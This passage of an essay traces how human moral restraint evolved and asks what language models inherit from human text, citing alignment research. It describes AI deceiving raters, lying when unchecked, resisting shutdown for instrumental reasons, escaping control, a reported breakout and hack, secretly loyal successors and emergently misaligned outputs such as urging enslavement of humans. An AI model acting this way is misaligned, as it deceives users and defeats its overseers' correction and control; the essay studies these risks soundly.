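Bands also punish only the people they catch. Someone like Hume's sensible knave, who cheats seldom and in secret, would have survived, so punishment may have favoured cunning as much as conscience. Boehm partly accepted this, drawing on the biologist Richard Alexander, who described conscience as a voice that tells us how far we can safely go in serving our own interests. But Boehm thought people also absorb their group's rules and feel ashamed when they break them.

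### Hot and cold aggression

The primatologist Richard Wrangham distinguishes two kinds of aggression to explain how executions could make a species less violent, even though the executioners must be willing to kill. Reactive aggression is a hot-tempered response to a threat or insult, and proactive aggression is a planned attack with a goal. He told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that the two involve the same parts of the brain but different connections between them, so selection can change one without the other. Breeders have produced rats that are high in proactive aggression and low in reactive aggression.

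*Two types of aggression in human evolution* (Wrangham, 2017) argues that people resemble chimpanzees in their readiness for planned violence and bonobos in their mild tempers. Wrangham therefore thinks Hobbes was right about planned violence and Rousseau about temper. *Maladaptive Aggression* points out that the distinction between planned and angry violence is not always clear. A man who broods over an insult for a week and then ambushes his enemy is both angry and calculating.

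In most primate groups with several adult males, the strongest male becomes the alpha by beating the others one at a time, and he tends to father the most young. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, proposes that this system broke down in our ancestors shortly before 300,000 years ago, when language became good enough for them to conspire. Weaker men could find out whether others also wanted the alpha dead, agree on a plan and ambush him at little risk to themselves. Such killings removed men who lashed out at every challenger but not the men who planned the killings, so reactive aggression could decline over some 12,000 generations while proactive aggression stayed high.

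Chimpanzees also kill members of their own group, but Wrangham found no support for Boehm's view that they single out bullies as people do. In the 13 gang attacks on adult males that he examined, the alpha was an attacker in six and the victim in three, and most of the attacks seemed to grow out of fights over rank. The counts are rough because there were so few cases.

In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham (2019) compared his explanation with eight others, including women's choice of gentler husbands, greater self-control and the invention of weapons. His main objection to several is that a strong man could have used force. If nobody wanted to hunt with him, he could have taken their meat, as male lions take the kills of lionesses. Weapons would have helped weaker men stop him, but spears are at least 400,000 years old and Neanderthals had them too.

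Wrangham's own explanation has a similar gap. It requires our ancestors to have had better language than Neanderthals before they became gentler, and he admits that nobody has explained why they would. Other researchers have suggested that coalitions didn't need to kill anyone because ostracism was enough. Wrangham replies that nobody has shown ostracism would work without a threat of execution behind it. That is true, but nobody knows how often early humans executed people either. Not everyone who accepts that humans became gentler thinks executions were the cause. *Swearing as a catalyst of technological development* (2026) instead lists changes in foraging, a worsening climate, the settling of new territory and shared child care as causes.

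### Foxes, bonobos, skulls and genes

Nobody can observe how people behaved 300,000 years ago, so Wrangham looks for traces of their temperament in their bodies. Domesticated mammals tend to have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brains than their wild relatives, and often have floppy ears and white patches. Biologists call these traits the domestication syndrome. If selection against reactive aggression produces the syndrome, finding it in humans would be evidence that such selection took place. Wrangham calls the process self-domestication because no other species controlled human breeding.

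The best-known evidence comes from Siberia, where the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding only the tamest farm foxes in the 1950s. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that within six generations some foxes wagged their tails and had white spots, floppy ears or curly tails, although nobody had selected for these traits. *Molecules, Mechanisms, and Disorders of Self-Domestication* reports that after 15 generations the tame foxes had about half as much of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood as wild ones.

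However, Belyaev did not start with wild foxes. *Fear and Foxes* explains that his foxes' ancestors included Canadian farm foxes, which breeders had chosen partly because they would reproduce in captivity. Kathryn Lord and colleagues argued that these farm foxes already had the supposed by-products of tameness, and they could not find a single species that met their criteria for the full syndrome. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* describes Melinda Zeder's reply that signs of the syndrome in the first foxes can hardly prove that it doesn't exist. She is right, but those signs make it harder to tell what Belyaev's selection added. The dispute is mostly about ears and coats, so the experiment remains good evidence that breeding can change an animal's temperament within decades.

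Researchers also disagree about what could link tameness to a short face. One theory is that selecting for tameness might favour animals with fewer neural crest cells. These cells in the embryo later form parts of the face, the pigment cells and the adrenal glands, so having fewer of them could change all these traits together. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, reject this theory as a unified explanation of domestication. If coat colour and stress had a common cause, one should predict the other, but *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* found that a dog's pigmentation did not predict its level of the stress hormone cortisol.

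The human genetic evidence depends partly on this theory. Wrangham cites work on BAZ1B, a gene that regulates neural crest cells and seems to be less active in modern humans than in Neanderthals. People with Williams syndrome, who lack one copy of the gene, have distinctive faces and are unusually friendly to strangers. But they also lack one copy of each of about two dozen neighbouring genes, any of which could affect their friendliness.

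Human skulls changed in the expected direction. The oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils, about 315,000 years old, have shorter faces, smaller teeth and lighter brows than earlier humans, and the trend continued. A softer diet, or several unrelated changes, might also explain the smaller teeth and faces. Direct evidence of fighting supports Wrangham less, because about 5 per cent of both early modern human and Neanderthal skulls have injuries. Hunting could have caused many of these injuries, however.

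Bonobos were the first wild animals researchers proposed as a case of self-domestication. They have smaller teeth and shorter faces than chimpanzees, and their males are less dangerous. Wrangham thinks bonobos may have become gentler because females band together against aggressive males, so even on his account a species can become gentler without executions. But Maud Mouginot and colleagues (2024) found that male bonobos in the Congo attacked other males about three times as often as male chimpanzees in Tanzania did, and that in both species more aggressive males mated more. Bonobos are not known to kill one another as chimpanzees do, so their fights may be less serious rather than less frequent. Such frequent attacks make bonobos a weaker example of selection against hot tempers.

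### How a norm becomes a motive

A mild-tempered person may still lack a conscience and cheat his neighbours. Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson (2017) used a computer model to study how people could have evolved to value following norms for its own sake. In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, simulated people decide whether to contribute to a group project and whether to punish those who don't.

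Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, set out the part of the model that deals with contributions. Each person's material payoff is

π = *bP* − *cx*,

where *x* is 1 for someone who contributes and 0 for someone who doesn't, and *c* is what a contributor gives up. *P* is the group's total effort compared with that of the average group, and every member receives *bP* whether or not he contributed. People then choose the action with the higher utility,

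*u* = (1 − *η*)π + *ηvx*.

Here *v* is the satisfaction of following the norm, and *η* (eta) measures how far a person has internalised it. *η* ranges from 0, for someone who considers only his payoff, to 1, for someone who considers only the norm.

Suppose that *b*, *c* and *v* are all 1 and that the average group has four contributors. One more contributor raises *P* by a quarter, so he gives up 1, gets back 0.25 and loses 0.75. He will contribute only if *ηv* is greater than (1 − *η*) × 0.75, which requires an *η* above 0.43. If the others would fine him 0.5 for not contributing, he loses only 0.25 by contributing, and an *η* above 0.20 is enough. Punishment can therefore get people to contribute when their norms alone are too weak.

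In the model, people inherit *η* from their parents with small random changes, and it stays fixed for life. Within a group, people with higher payoffs have more children, which favours those who let others do the work. But groups that make more effort leave more descendant groups. Gavrilets and Richerson started with people who cared nothing for the norm, and found that internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions, until cooperation became "instinctive". Most people ended up with a moderate *η*, but a few would make extreme sacrifices for the group, and some remained unaffected by norms.

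Internalisation evolved much more easily when groups promoted punishing free riders, while promoting contributions alone had little effect. Kido and Takezawa, in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, reached a similar conclusion. Punishers go to trouble that other contributors avoid, but Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, showed that this disadvantage shrinks as free riders become rare, because there is hardly anyone left to punish.

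*Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021) presents another model, which addresses the careful knave, who cheats only when he is unlikely to be caught. In the model, half of all actions go unobserved, and people know how likely they are to be caught. A minority who have internalised the norm still raise cooperation among the rest.

Lozano and colleagues added fights, in which higher-ranking people usually took the shares of lower-ranking ones. With no limit on differences in rank, about half the population contributed, the other half lived off them, and almost nobody internalised the norm. With limits, internalisation spread, even though nobody in this version could punish free riders. This fits Boehm's view that bands had to control their bullies before a conscience could be worth having. It also suggests that punishing free riders may not always be necessary.

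All these results come from simulations, so they show only what could have happened. Gavrilets and Richerson's model also relies on competition between groups, in which more cooperative groups replace the rest. Wrangham doubts that this had much effect on human genes, because bands rarely died out and people often moved between them.

### Institutions and the norms people learn

In Gavrilets and Richerson's model, contributing is always right, but real societies disagree about what is right. Robert Boyd, Richerson and Joseph Henrich explain these differences through cultural evolution. People copy successful neighbours and the majority, so groups develop different customs. Groups whose customs help them cooperate tend to win wars and attract migrants, and other groups imitate them. People who easily learned norms and felt shame would have done well in such groups, so genes for these tendencies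 could spread too. Richerson and Henrich's *Tribal Social Instincts and the Cultural Evolution of Institutions* (2012) treats institutions as products of both evolved psychology and cultural history. *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (2025) models norms and cooperation as evolving together.

Henrich and colleagues (2010) used economic games in which people from 15 societies, including foragers, herders and Americans, divided money with an anonymous stranger. People gave more in communities that bought more of their food in markets, which suggests that people learn to treat strangers fairly by trading with them regularly. But communities that already treated strangers fairly may also have found it easier to trade.

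Strong enforcement does not always produce strong norms. The Kuba Kingdom in central Africa had courts, police and taxes from the seventeenth century, while its neighbours had little central government. Sara Lowes and colleagues (2017) compared descendants of both groups living in the same Congolese city. The Kuba descendants were more likely to cheat for money in private tasks. Lowes and colleagues suggest that parents put less effort into teaching children to follow rules when the state would enforce them anyway. The evidence comes from one kingdom with a violent colonial history, but it counts against any simple idea that punishment leads people to follow rules when no one is watching.

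Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017) argue in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules* that the cultural account pays too little attention to power within groups, and that rules largely reflect the interests of those best able to enforce them. The same objection applies to Boehm's theory. A coalition that could kill a bully could also kill anyone who defied it, and Wrangham notes that people could be killed for having a reputation for bringing bad luck. Such punishment would have favoured people who conformed, whether or not the rules were kind.

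Wrangham also thinks group norms may have developed too late to start self-domestication, and he points out that societies with more war tend to have more personal violence. But the timing is uncertain. *From Physical Aggression to Verbal Behavior* dates the relevant fossil changes to about 80,000 years ago, when there is much more evidence of sophisticated culture.

### How long would restraint outlast enforcement?

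If punishment suddenly stopped, these accounts would predict different rates of change.

| What past enforcement changed | After one generation without enforcement | After many generations |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited temper (Boehm, Wrangham) | Tempers stay mild, but bullies and plotters have less to fear | Hot tempers return slowly, if aggressive people have more children |
| Inherited capacity to internalise norms (Gavrilets and Richerson) | People with strong norms carry on, and people with weak ones stop | The capacity itself may decline |
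| Learned norms (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich) | Adults keep most of their norms, but children begin to learn different ones | Norms come to fit whatever the new institutions reward |

In the worked example, people with an *η* between 0.20 and 0.43 would stop contributing as soon as the fines ended. Adults with stronger norms would probably change little, because people begin to internalise norms in early childhood and rarely give them up, according to *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology*. The cultural account therefore predicts that the largest changes would come about a generation after the fines ended, while genetic change would take far longer.

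The police strikes in Montreal and elsewhere were too short to test this. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) found a longer test in the parking tickets of United Nations diplomats in New York, whose immunity let them ignore fines until late 2002. Diplomats from Norway and Sweden had no unpaid tickets, while those from Kuwait averaged more than 200 a year each. Diplomats from more corrupt countries generally had more unpaid tickets. Norms that people learned at home can explain these differences, but a mildness inherited by all humans cannot. When the city began taking away offenders' diplomatic number plates, violations fell by about 98 per cent, so most of the offenders had been able to obey the rules before then.

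There is no comparable evidence covering many generations, because no known society has gone that long without enforcing its norms. Even bands without police, like Cephu's, punish people who break them.

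## Which parts of human morality could an AI learn from human data?

When enforcement stops, a person still has an inherited temperament and the norms they learned as a child. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has only what it got from training. In pretraining, the first stage, it learns to predict the next word in large amounts of mostly human text. Post-training then shapes how it answers and acts, using examples, ratings from people or other AIs, or rewards for success. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

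No language model is therefore good by default, if "by default" means without being taught. The more useful questions are whether a model would behave well without enforcement and whether it could have anything like an unselfish motive.

Predicting what people say about morality is different from being motivated to act on it. To predict a novel in which a clerk finds the safe unlocked, a model has to predict how a thief would act as well as how an honest man would. People can also know what is right without doing it, like the children who said they should share their stickers equally but kept most of them.

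The accounts of human restraint make different predictions about what a model could learn from text.

| If human restraint comes from | A model could learn | Its restraint would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn social drives | How people with those drives talk and act | In situations unlike any that people have written about |
| Learned norms | Most of the norms, including cruel ones | Where the norms are bad, or people seldom follow them |
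| Punishment and reputation | To behave well when someone is watching | When nobody can check |
| Lasting differences between people | To imitate honest people and cheats | When training or a user's request brings out a cheat |

### Byrnes on the reward of approval

Blair thought children learn not to hit because they find another child's crying unpleasant. If he is right, a model could learn from text that people stop, apologise and offer comfort when someone cries, without coming to find crying unpleasant. The model might behave as a person would in familiar situations. In a new one, it would have only its examples to rely on, whereas a person would still be troubled by someone's distress.

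In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with innate rewards, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. One of these, which he calls Approval Reward, makes us feel good when someone paying attention to us is pleased, and bad when she is displeased. The reward then spreads to similar situations, so even imagining what a friend would think feels good or bad. Byrnes thinks this is why people take pride in following norms when nobody is watching. It also helps them to be prudent, since someone saving up for a car can feel proud of the plan months before she gets the car.

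Byrnes argues that ordinary rewards would not have this effect on a machine. If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed her robot following a rule, the robot would learn to get noticed following rules, because she can reward only what she sees. On his account, Approval Reward also responds to a person's own thoughts and plans, so merely intending to cheat can feel shameful. Researchers nearly always use rewards like the button. Byrnes therefore expects AI built mainly on reinforcement learning to lack Approval Reward unless programmers add it, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

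Language models are a different case because they imitate people who have the drive. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes credits imitation for how easily developers can get helpful and honest behaviour from today's models, but he doesn't expect this to last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that, in practice, an AI can do something difficult only by imitating people who know how to do it or by searching for actions that achieve a goal. He thinks imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people have already done. An AI that made centuries of discoveries by itself would have to select its ideas by their results. The influence of human examples would then gradually fade, and the AI would lie and cheat when doing so helped it reach its goal.

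The weakest step in the argument is the claim that pursuing goals leads to ruthlessness. People invented writing and science by pursuing goals, and most of them did not become ruthless. Byrnes replied that people evolved social instincts that prevent it. A reader asked whether a model could learn by imitation how people pursue goals, including their social instincts. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate someone who knows a subject, but not the process by which a person comes to understand a new one. This may be true of current models, but nobody has shown that it must hold for later ones.

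Byrnes's account of the brain is also speculative. In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, he acknowledged that scientists have not yet found the groups of neurons that, on his theory, mark another person as a friend or an enemy. A reader asked how a wish for approval could have led people to start punishing wrongdoers, since punishing a liar wins approval only where people already see punishment as a sign of valuing honesty. Byrnes suggested that ordinary quarrels came first. Two sisters who want different dinners get angry with each other, and onlookers learn that anger signals disapproval. After that, getting angry with a liar can impress someone who values honesty. He had not worked out in detail how a quarrel turns a friend into an enemy.

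The evidence on people gives Byrnes's theory some support. In the die-roll studies, people wanted to look honest as well as be honest. But two-year-olds seem just as relieved when somebody else does the helping, which a wish for approval does not explain. Byrnes explains such cases with a second drive, Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's happiness pleasant in itself. He doesn't think sympathy alone would make an AI safe. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he warns that a powerful AI with only sympathy might strap everyone to tables and drug them into bliss.

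### How much comes from culture?

Others would reply to Byrnes that people absorb much of their morality from their culture, and that a culture's rules are in its writing. Psychologists disagree about how much this depends on inborn mechanisms. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a "norm system", mental mechanisms for picking up local rules, following them and punishing people who break them. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the common view that people inherit such specialised mechanisms genetically. She proposes that norms are a product of cultural evolution, and that we recognise them by how people comply with them, enforce them and comment on them. If she is right, a model may be missing less than Byrnes thinks, because much of what people write is comment on how others behave.

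But people may need an inborn drive to learn from their culture. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that, from early in human history, approval and disapproval helped to pass on norms by acting as reward and punishment. Approval can only reward a child who likes it. A language model can learn which words come next without liking anything, so it can probably learn what a norm requires without such a drive. It is much less certain that the model would follow the norm when it had a reason not to.

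Text also contains bad norms. Writers have defended revenge, slavery and contempt for outsiders, often eloquently. Whether children come to share with strangers depends on what the adults around them think is right, and a model may likewise learn bad norms as readily as good ones. A model that could imitate only decent people would be bad at predicting text. Ordinary restraint leaves little trace in writing because people rarely record things like walking past a stranger's coat without taking it.

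### The case for alignment by default

"Alignment by default" is the view that AI trained on human text tends to behave acceptably unless something interferes. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* defends this view against an older picture of advanced AI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates with a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. The machine might understand human values well and still ignore them, because they are not its objective.

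Cosmos Institute points out that developers instead built systems that learn from human language, which is full of moral relations. Someone who makes a promise is bound by it, someone who is accused is expected to answer, and someone who offers an excuse concedes that there was a standard to meet. A model that predicts language well has to learn these relations. The essay calls the result a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what counts as a reasonable answer. Post-training then makes some of this behaviour more likely without having to create it from nothing.

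This is a good explanation of why it is fairly easy to train a model to be helpful, but a less convincing reason to expect the model to stay helpful. The essay considers the objection that an actor who can play both a saint and a villain is not therefore a saint. It answers that post-training works because the model has learned the whole range of human moral life. But that only means that training can easily bring out the saint. Different training could bring out the villain, and the essay accepts that a little further training can remove what post-training added.

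The essay also accepts that models inherit both human virtues and human vices. They bluff, flatter, cut corners and hide mistakes, much as employees do when they have too much work and too little supervision. Cosmos Institute finds this reassuring because the remedies are familiar, such as clearer instructions, better review and better incentives. However, review and incentives are forms of enforcement. A model that needs them to be honest about unfinished work isn't honest by default, if "by default" means without enforcement.

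The essay names two findings that would count against the view. The first is that models fresh from pretraining are equally humanlike under all prompts. This test is easy to pass, since any model that has learned to predict human text will respond to its context. The second is that developers could align an AI just as easily without any human data. This would be a much better test, but it is hard to carry out. The view also predicts that larger models should behave better even without better post-training. Developers usually increase model size and improve post-training at the same time, so better behaviour in newer models is weak evidence for either explanation.

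### Rewards for not getting caught

If punishment and reputation keep people honest, a model might learn from text that people behave well only when others are watching. But text also describes people who return wallets in secret, and many people in the die-roll studies were honest in private. Reinforcement learning probably carries a greater risk of teaching a model this pattern, because raters can reward only what they notice.

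Suppose a model earns 1 point for a false answer that its raters believe, loses 4 points for one they catch, and gets 0 points for admitting it doesn't know. If raters catch one false answer in ten, a false answer earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points on average, so training makes false answers more common. Raters would have to catch more than one in five to reverse this. Even then, training could reward false answers on subjects where raters seldom spot mistakes. Byrnes means this when he says that "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying".

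If raters caught every lie, the model would get no reward for lying. But its training record would fit two rules equally well, "be honest" and "be honest when someone can check", so the rewards alone would not determine which rule it follows when nobody is checking. The sanctions account predicts that the model will learn the second rule, but this part of the inference is doubtful. A child whose parents punish every lie they discover may still grow up to tell the truth when no one can check. A model that has already learned from text what honesty is may also learn the first rule more easily because it is simpler.

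### Which kind of person does training select?

Some people seem to be honest without effort, while others have to resist the temptation to cheat. If these differences are lasting, a model trained on writing by both kinds of people will learn to imitate both, and its behaviour will depend on which kind post-training brings out.

Hume's knave is hard to remove in this way because he is honest whenever honesty benefits him. Suppose a pretrained model is equally ready to imitate an honest person and a knave who lies on half the occasions when lying would benefit him. Developers then train it on five honest answers. If lying would have benefited the knave each time, he would have only a 1 in 32 chance of giving all five answers. If training weights the two characters by how well they fit the examples, the honest one now has about 97 per cent of the weight (32/33). But if honesty served the knave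 better each time, both characters would have given the same answers, so their weights stay equal, even after thousands of polite, accurate answers to easy questions.

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that a model has something like a character. Even in people, a moral default is only a tendency in one kind of task. A model can play a nurse in one conversation and a swindler in the next if a user asks it to. Post-training may make one character much more likely without removing the others.

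### Breeding, not wild evolution

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour selfish AI, even though AI does not share the evolutionary history that may have made people selfish. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits spread better than others. AI systems vary, developers base new ones on old ones, and the less competitive ones fall out of use.

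The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that it matters who does the selecting. Dogs also meet the three conditions, but breeders have made most dogs friendly by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. People likewise decide which AI systems to copy, change and release. Companies mostly want obedient, helpful products, so competition between companies need not make the products themselves behave competitively. Boudry and Friederich compare this to aviation, where flying has become much safer even though airlines compete hard. They add that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people also breed fighting dogs, and an army may want a lethal AI.

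Belyaev's foxes support the idea that controlled breeding can change an animal's temperament quickly. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, a summary for general readers, remarks that dogs still sometimes bite because breeders have never completely removed the wolf's traits. A language model has no such ancestry, but nearly everything it learned from was written by humans, who did evolve. It could still pick up patterns of selfish behaviour from that text without competing for survival itself.

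In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that models produce deceptive text because people do, but says this is only the appearance of deception, because real deception benefits the deceiver and a deployed model has no survival at stake. He may be right about motives, but a customer who loses his savings to a chatbot loses the same amount either way. Boudry himself says the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

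Another problem is that breeders can select only for traits they observe. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that works out what its developers are selecting for and hides its selfishness. They reply that this scenario assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, whose argument needs evolution to produce the selfishness, but it doesn't address selfishness that came from human text or badly chosen rewards. Dogs are a poor comparison here because a dog cannot study its breeder's plans.

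Their paper also sets aside "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI would try to stay in operation and gain resources because both help with almost any goal. For example, an AI told to fetch coffee can't do it if someone switches it off. The argument doesn't require the AI to have evolved or to be selfish in the ordinary sense. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry answers that the argument relies on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. His own view that AI systems have no drives beyond what people program into them is also contested.

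Boudry and Friederich agree that selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous if they began to copy themselves without human control. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think people have underestimated this possibility. They add that imperfect attempts to wipe out such systems would favour the ones best at evading control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI will escape in this way one day, but he expects a long contest with defenders, like the one over computer viruses, rather than a catastrophe.

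People can control which AI systems get copied without controlling what those systems do. A reader of *What Does AI Want?* cited a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Those models had not evolved in the wild, so the incident doesn't refute Boudry and Friederich, but it does show that a fully domesticated AI can still attack outsiders.

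### Would human restraint survive unchecked power?

A model that learned all of human restraint might still be unsafe if it became far more powerful than the people around it. Human restraint developed among people who could usually punish one another, and it may depend on their ability to do so.

In his notes on social drives, Byrnes argues both for and against the idea that honesty depends on the fear of getting caught. He is unusually careful about honesty, and when he is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A sufficiently powerful AI could make plans with practically no chance of getting caught, so the same thought would no longer restrain it. But Byrnes also dislikes the idea of lying to people who wouldn't mind, and he will openly disagree with someone who will think less of him for it. He takes this to mean that he is mainly protecting his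 pride in being honest. People also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, although they can't win a cartoon character's approval by deceiving it.

Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind could survive extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way. An AI that wanted a particular person's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because the approval depends on seeming honest. He would rather start with a dislike of confusion, which he thinks can grow into pride in finding out the truth and sharing it. He bases this largely on introspection about his own temperament, which is weak evidence about other people and even weaker evidence about machines.

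Some of the diplomats who could ignore parking fines in New York never abused their immunity, so a small amount of unchecked power does not corrupt everyone. Many dictators, who had far more power, behaved terribly, but they are a biased sample because people who gain absolute power have usually fought for it and were probably more ruthless than most to begin with. Byrnes offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. He thinks Lee stayed sane and humble through 30 years of power in Singapore, but notes that Lee's power was not absolute.

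History therefore offers little evidence of what an ordinary honest person would do with unlimited power, and researchers can't test this by giving someone Glaucon's ring of invisibility. They can at least put an AI in a situation where nobody seems to be watching.

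## How do AI systems trained on human data behave when tested?

Researchers can choose all the text a language model learns from, starting from the beginning of its training, whereas they can't raise children without moral teaching. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model that differed only in how their training text described AI. Each version was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and learned from about 550 billion words or parts of words.

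The researchers trained one version on ordinary web text and another on similar text without most of the material about AI. For the other two, they added invented articles, reports and stories, which made up about 1 per cent of the text. In one set, AIs in high-stakes situations did things like deceiving people or seeking power. In the other, the AIs behaved as their developers would want, often after considering the alternative.

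The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with one "aligned" action and one "misaligned" action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents described situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the other 1,503.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios like the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
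|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45 per cent is weak evidence that ordinary text makes a model misaligned. A small model may not have learned a consistent pattern of how an AI would behave. The fall to 9 per cent is much harder to dismiss. The model can't just have memorised the answers, because it did equally well on scenarios without matching documents, although both sets of scenarios came from writing about AI safety.

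All four models then went through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on extra text about good AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The gap had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 25. Oddly, the model trained on extra text about bad AIs also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct bad behaviour that a model has already learned to recognise. If so, removing every example of bad behaviour from the training data would not be the best way to make a model behave well.

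The experiment varied text about AI, but all four models learned from much the same writing about promises, theft and kindness. We therefore can't tell from the results how much that writing matters. The results do suggest that a model learns from text how a certain character behaves, and then behaves that way when someone gives it that role.

The model may learn something fairly narrow. When the researchers used fiction instead, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, the results were much worse. The successful documents also made little difference to the models' scores on broad personality traits. The tests asked models to choose between two described actions, which is different from acting. These models were too small for more realistic tests, and their post-training did not include the kind of reinforcement learning that worries Byrnes.

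### Does later training wash values out?

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) came closer to testing a moral value. They trained a small model on about 3,000 documents that presented concern for animals as part of making good decisions. It scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. The documents also made the model more compassionate towards people.

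The comparison was uneven because the first model learned from about 27 times as much relevant text. The documents also claimed that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy, so this experiment didn't separate the effect of moral values from the effect of text about AI either. The advantage disappeared after the model learned from 5,000 ordinary instruction-following examples unrelated to animals.

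Later training can weaken a model's values even when nobody trains it to be cruel, and some kinds of training seem to do more damage than others. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested a model that had learned compassion for animals in a similar way, and reports that the model's score fell from 60.2 to 35.7 per cent after training on general helpfulness but did not fall after training on coding.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer an explanation. They argue that a model fits a large body of training text more stubbornly than a small one, much as a stiff spring stretches less than a loose one. Suppose that a model learned from two sets of text of sizes *D*₁ and *D*₂, and that a little further training worsens its fit to them by Δ₁ and Δ₂. According to their theory, roughly,

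*D*₁ × Δ₁ = *D*₂ × Δ₂.

If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the post-training text, further training does 1,000 times as much damage to what the model learned in post-training as to what it learned in pretraining. This result depends on simplifying assumptions about how models store text, so the exact ratio matters less than the conclusion that post-training suffers more damage.

To test the idea, Ji and colleagues trained small models on up to 10,000 good examples (either safe answers or favourable film reviews), then on up to 2,000 bad ones. Models trained on more good examples started out better but got worse faster before levelling off. The early decline was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that the examples most at odds with a model's current answers should do the most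 to pull it back towards its earlier behaviour.

These experiments are weaker evidence of a pull towards pretraining than they seem, because the researchers were pushing the models towards bad answers, and a model that has improved more can also lose more. But the theory helps explain why one set of values lasted and the other didn't, since Tice and colleagues' main models learned from about 5.5 billion words or parts of words about good AIs, roughly a thousand times as much as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used.

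Under Ji's theory, a model would revert to whatever behavior its pretraining text made most likely, which need not be bad.

### From bad code to bad character

Training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour in many other situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that all contained a security flaw and never mentioned it. The trained model then gave misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. It said that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

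The same insecure code did not cause the change when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues think the change depended on the intention the answers seemed to reveal.

This makes sense if the model learns which character would have written the answers. Suppose it starts out 1,000 times more likely to imitate a decent programmer than a malicious one. The decent programmer leaves an unmentioned flaw in one answer in 100, and the malicious one does so in half of his answers, which makes him 50 times as likely to leave one. After training on two flawed answers, the model is therefore 2.5 times as likely to imitate the malicious programmer as the decent one (50 × 50/1,000). But if the user had asked for the flaw, both programmers would have supplied it, and these odds would not change.

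Betley and colleagues also describe more direct evidence from other researchers, who found a "toxic persona" pattern of activity inside a model. Training on insecure code strengthened the pattern, which then appeared in response to unrelated questions. Models that have only been pretrained can also develop emergent misalignment, so it doesn't depend on post-training. The bad character probably comes from the pretraining text.

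The model gave bad answers only about one time in five, though, and it gave more of them when a question looked like its training examples. A model that had fully become a villain would presumably give bad answers more often. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise describe the effect as broad but uneven in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They could partly predict how a model would answer a question after the narrow training by looking at its internal activity on the same question before the training.

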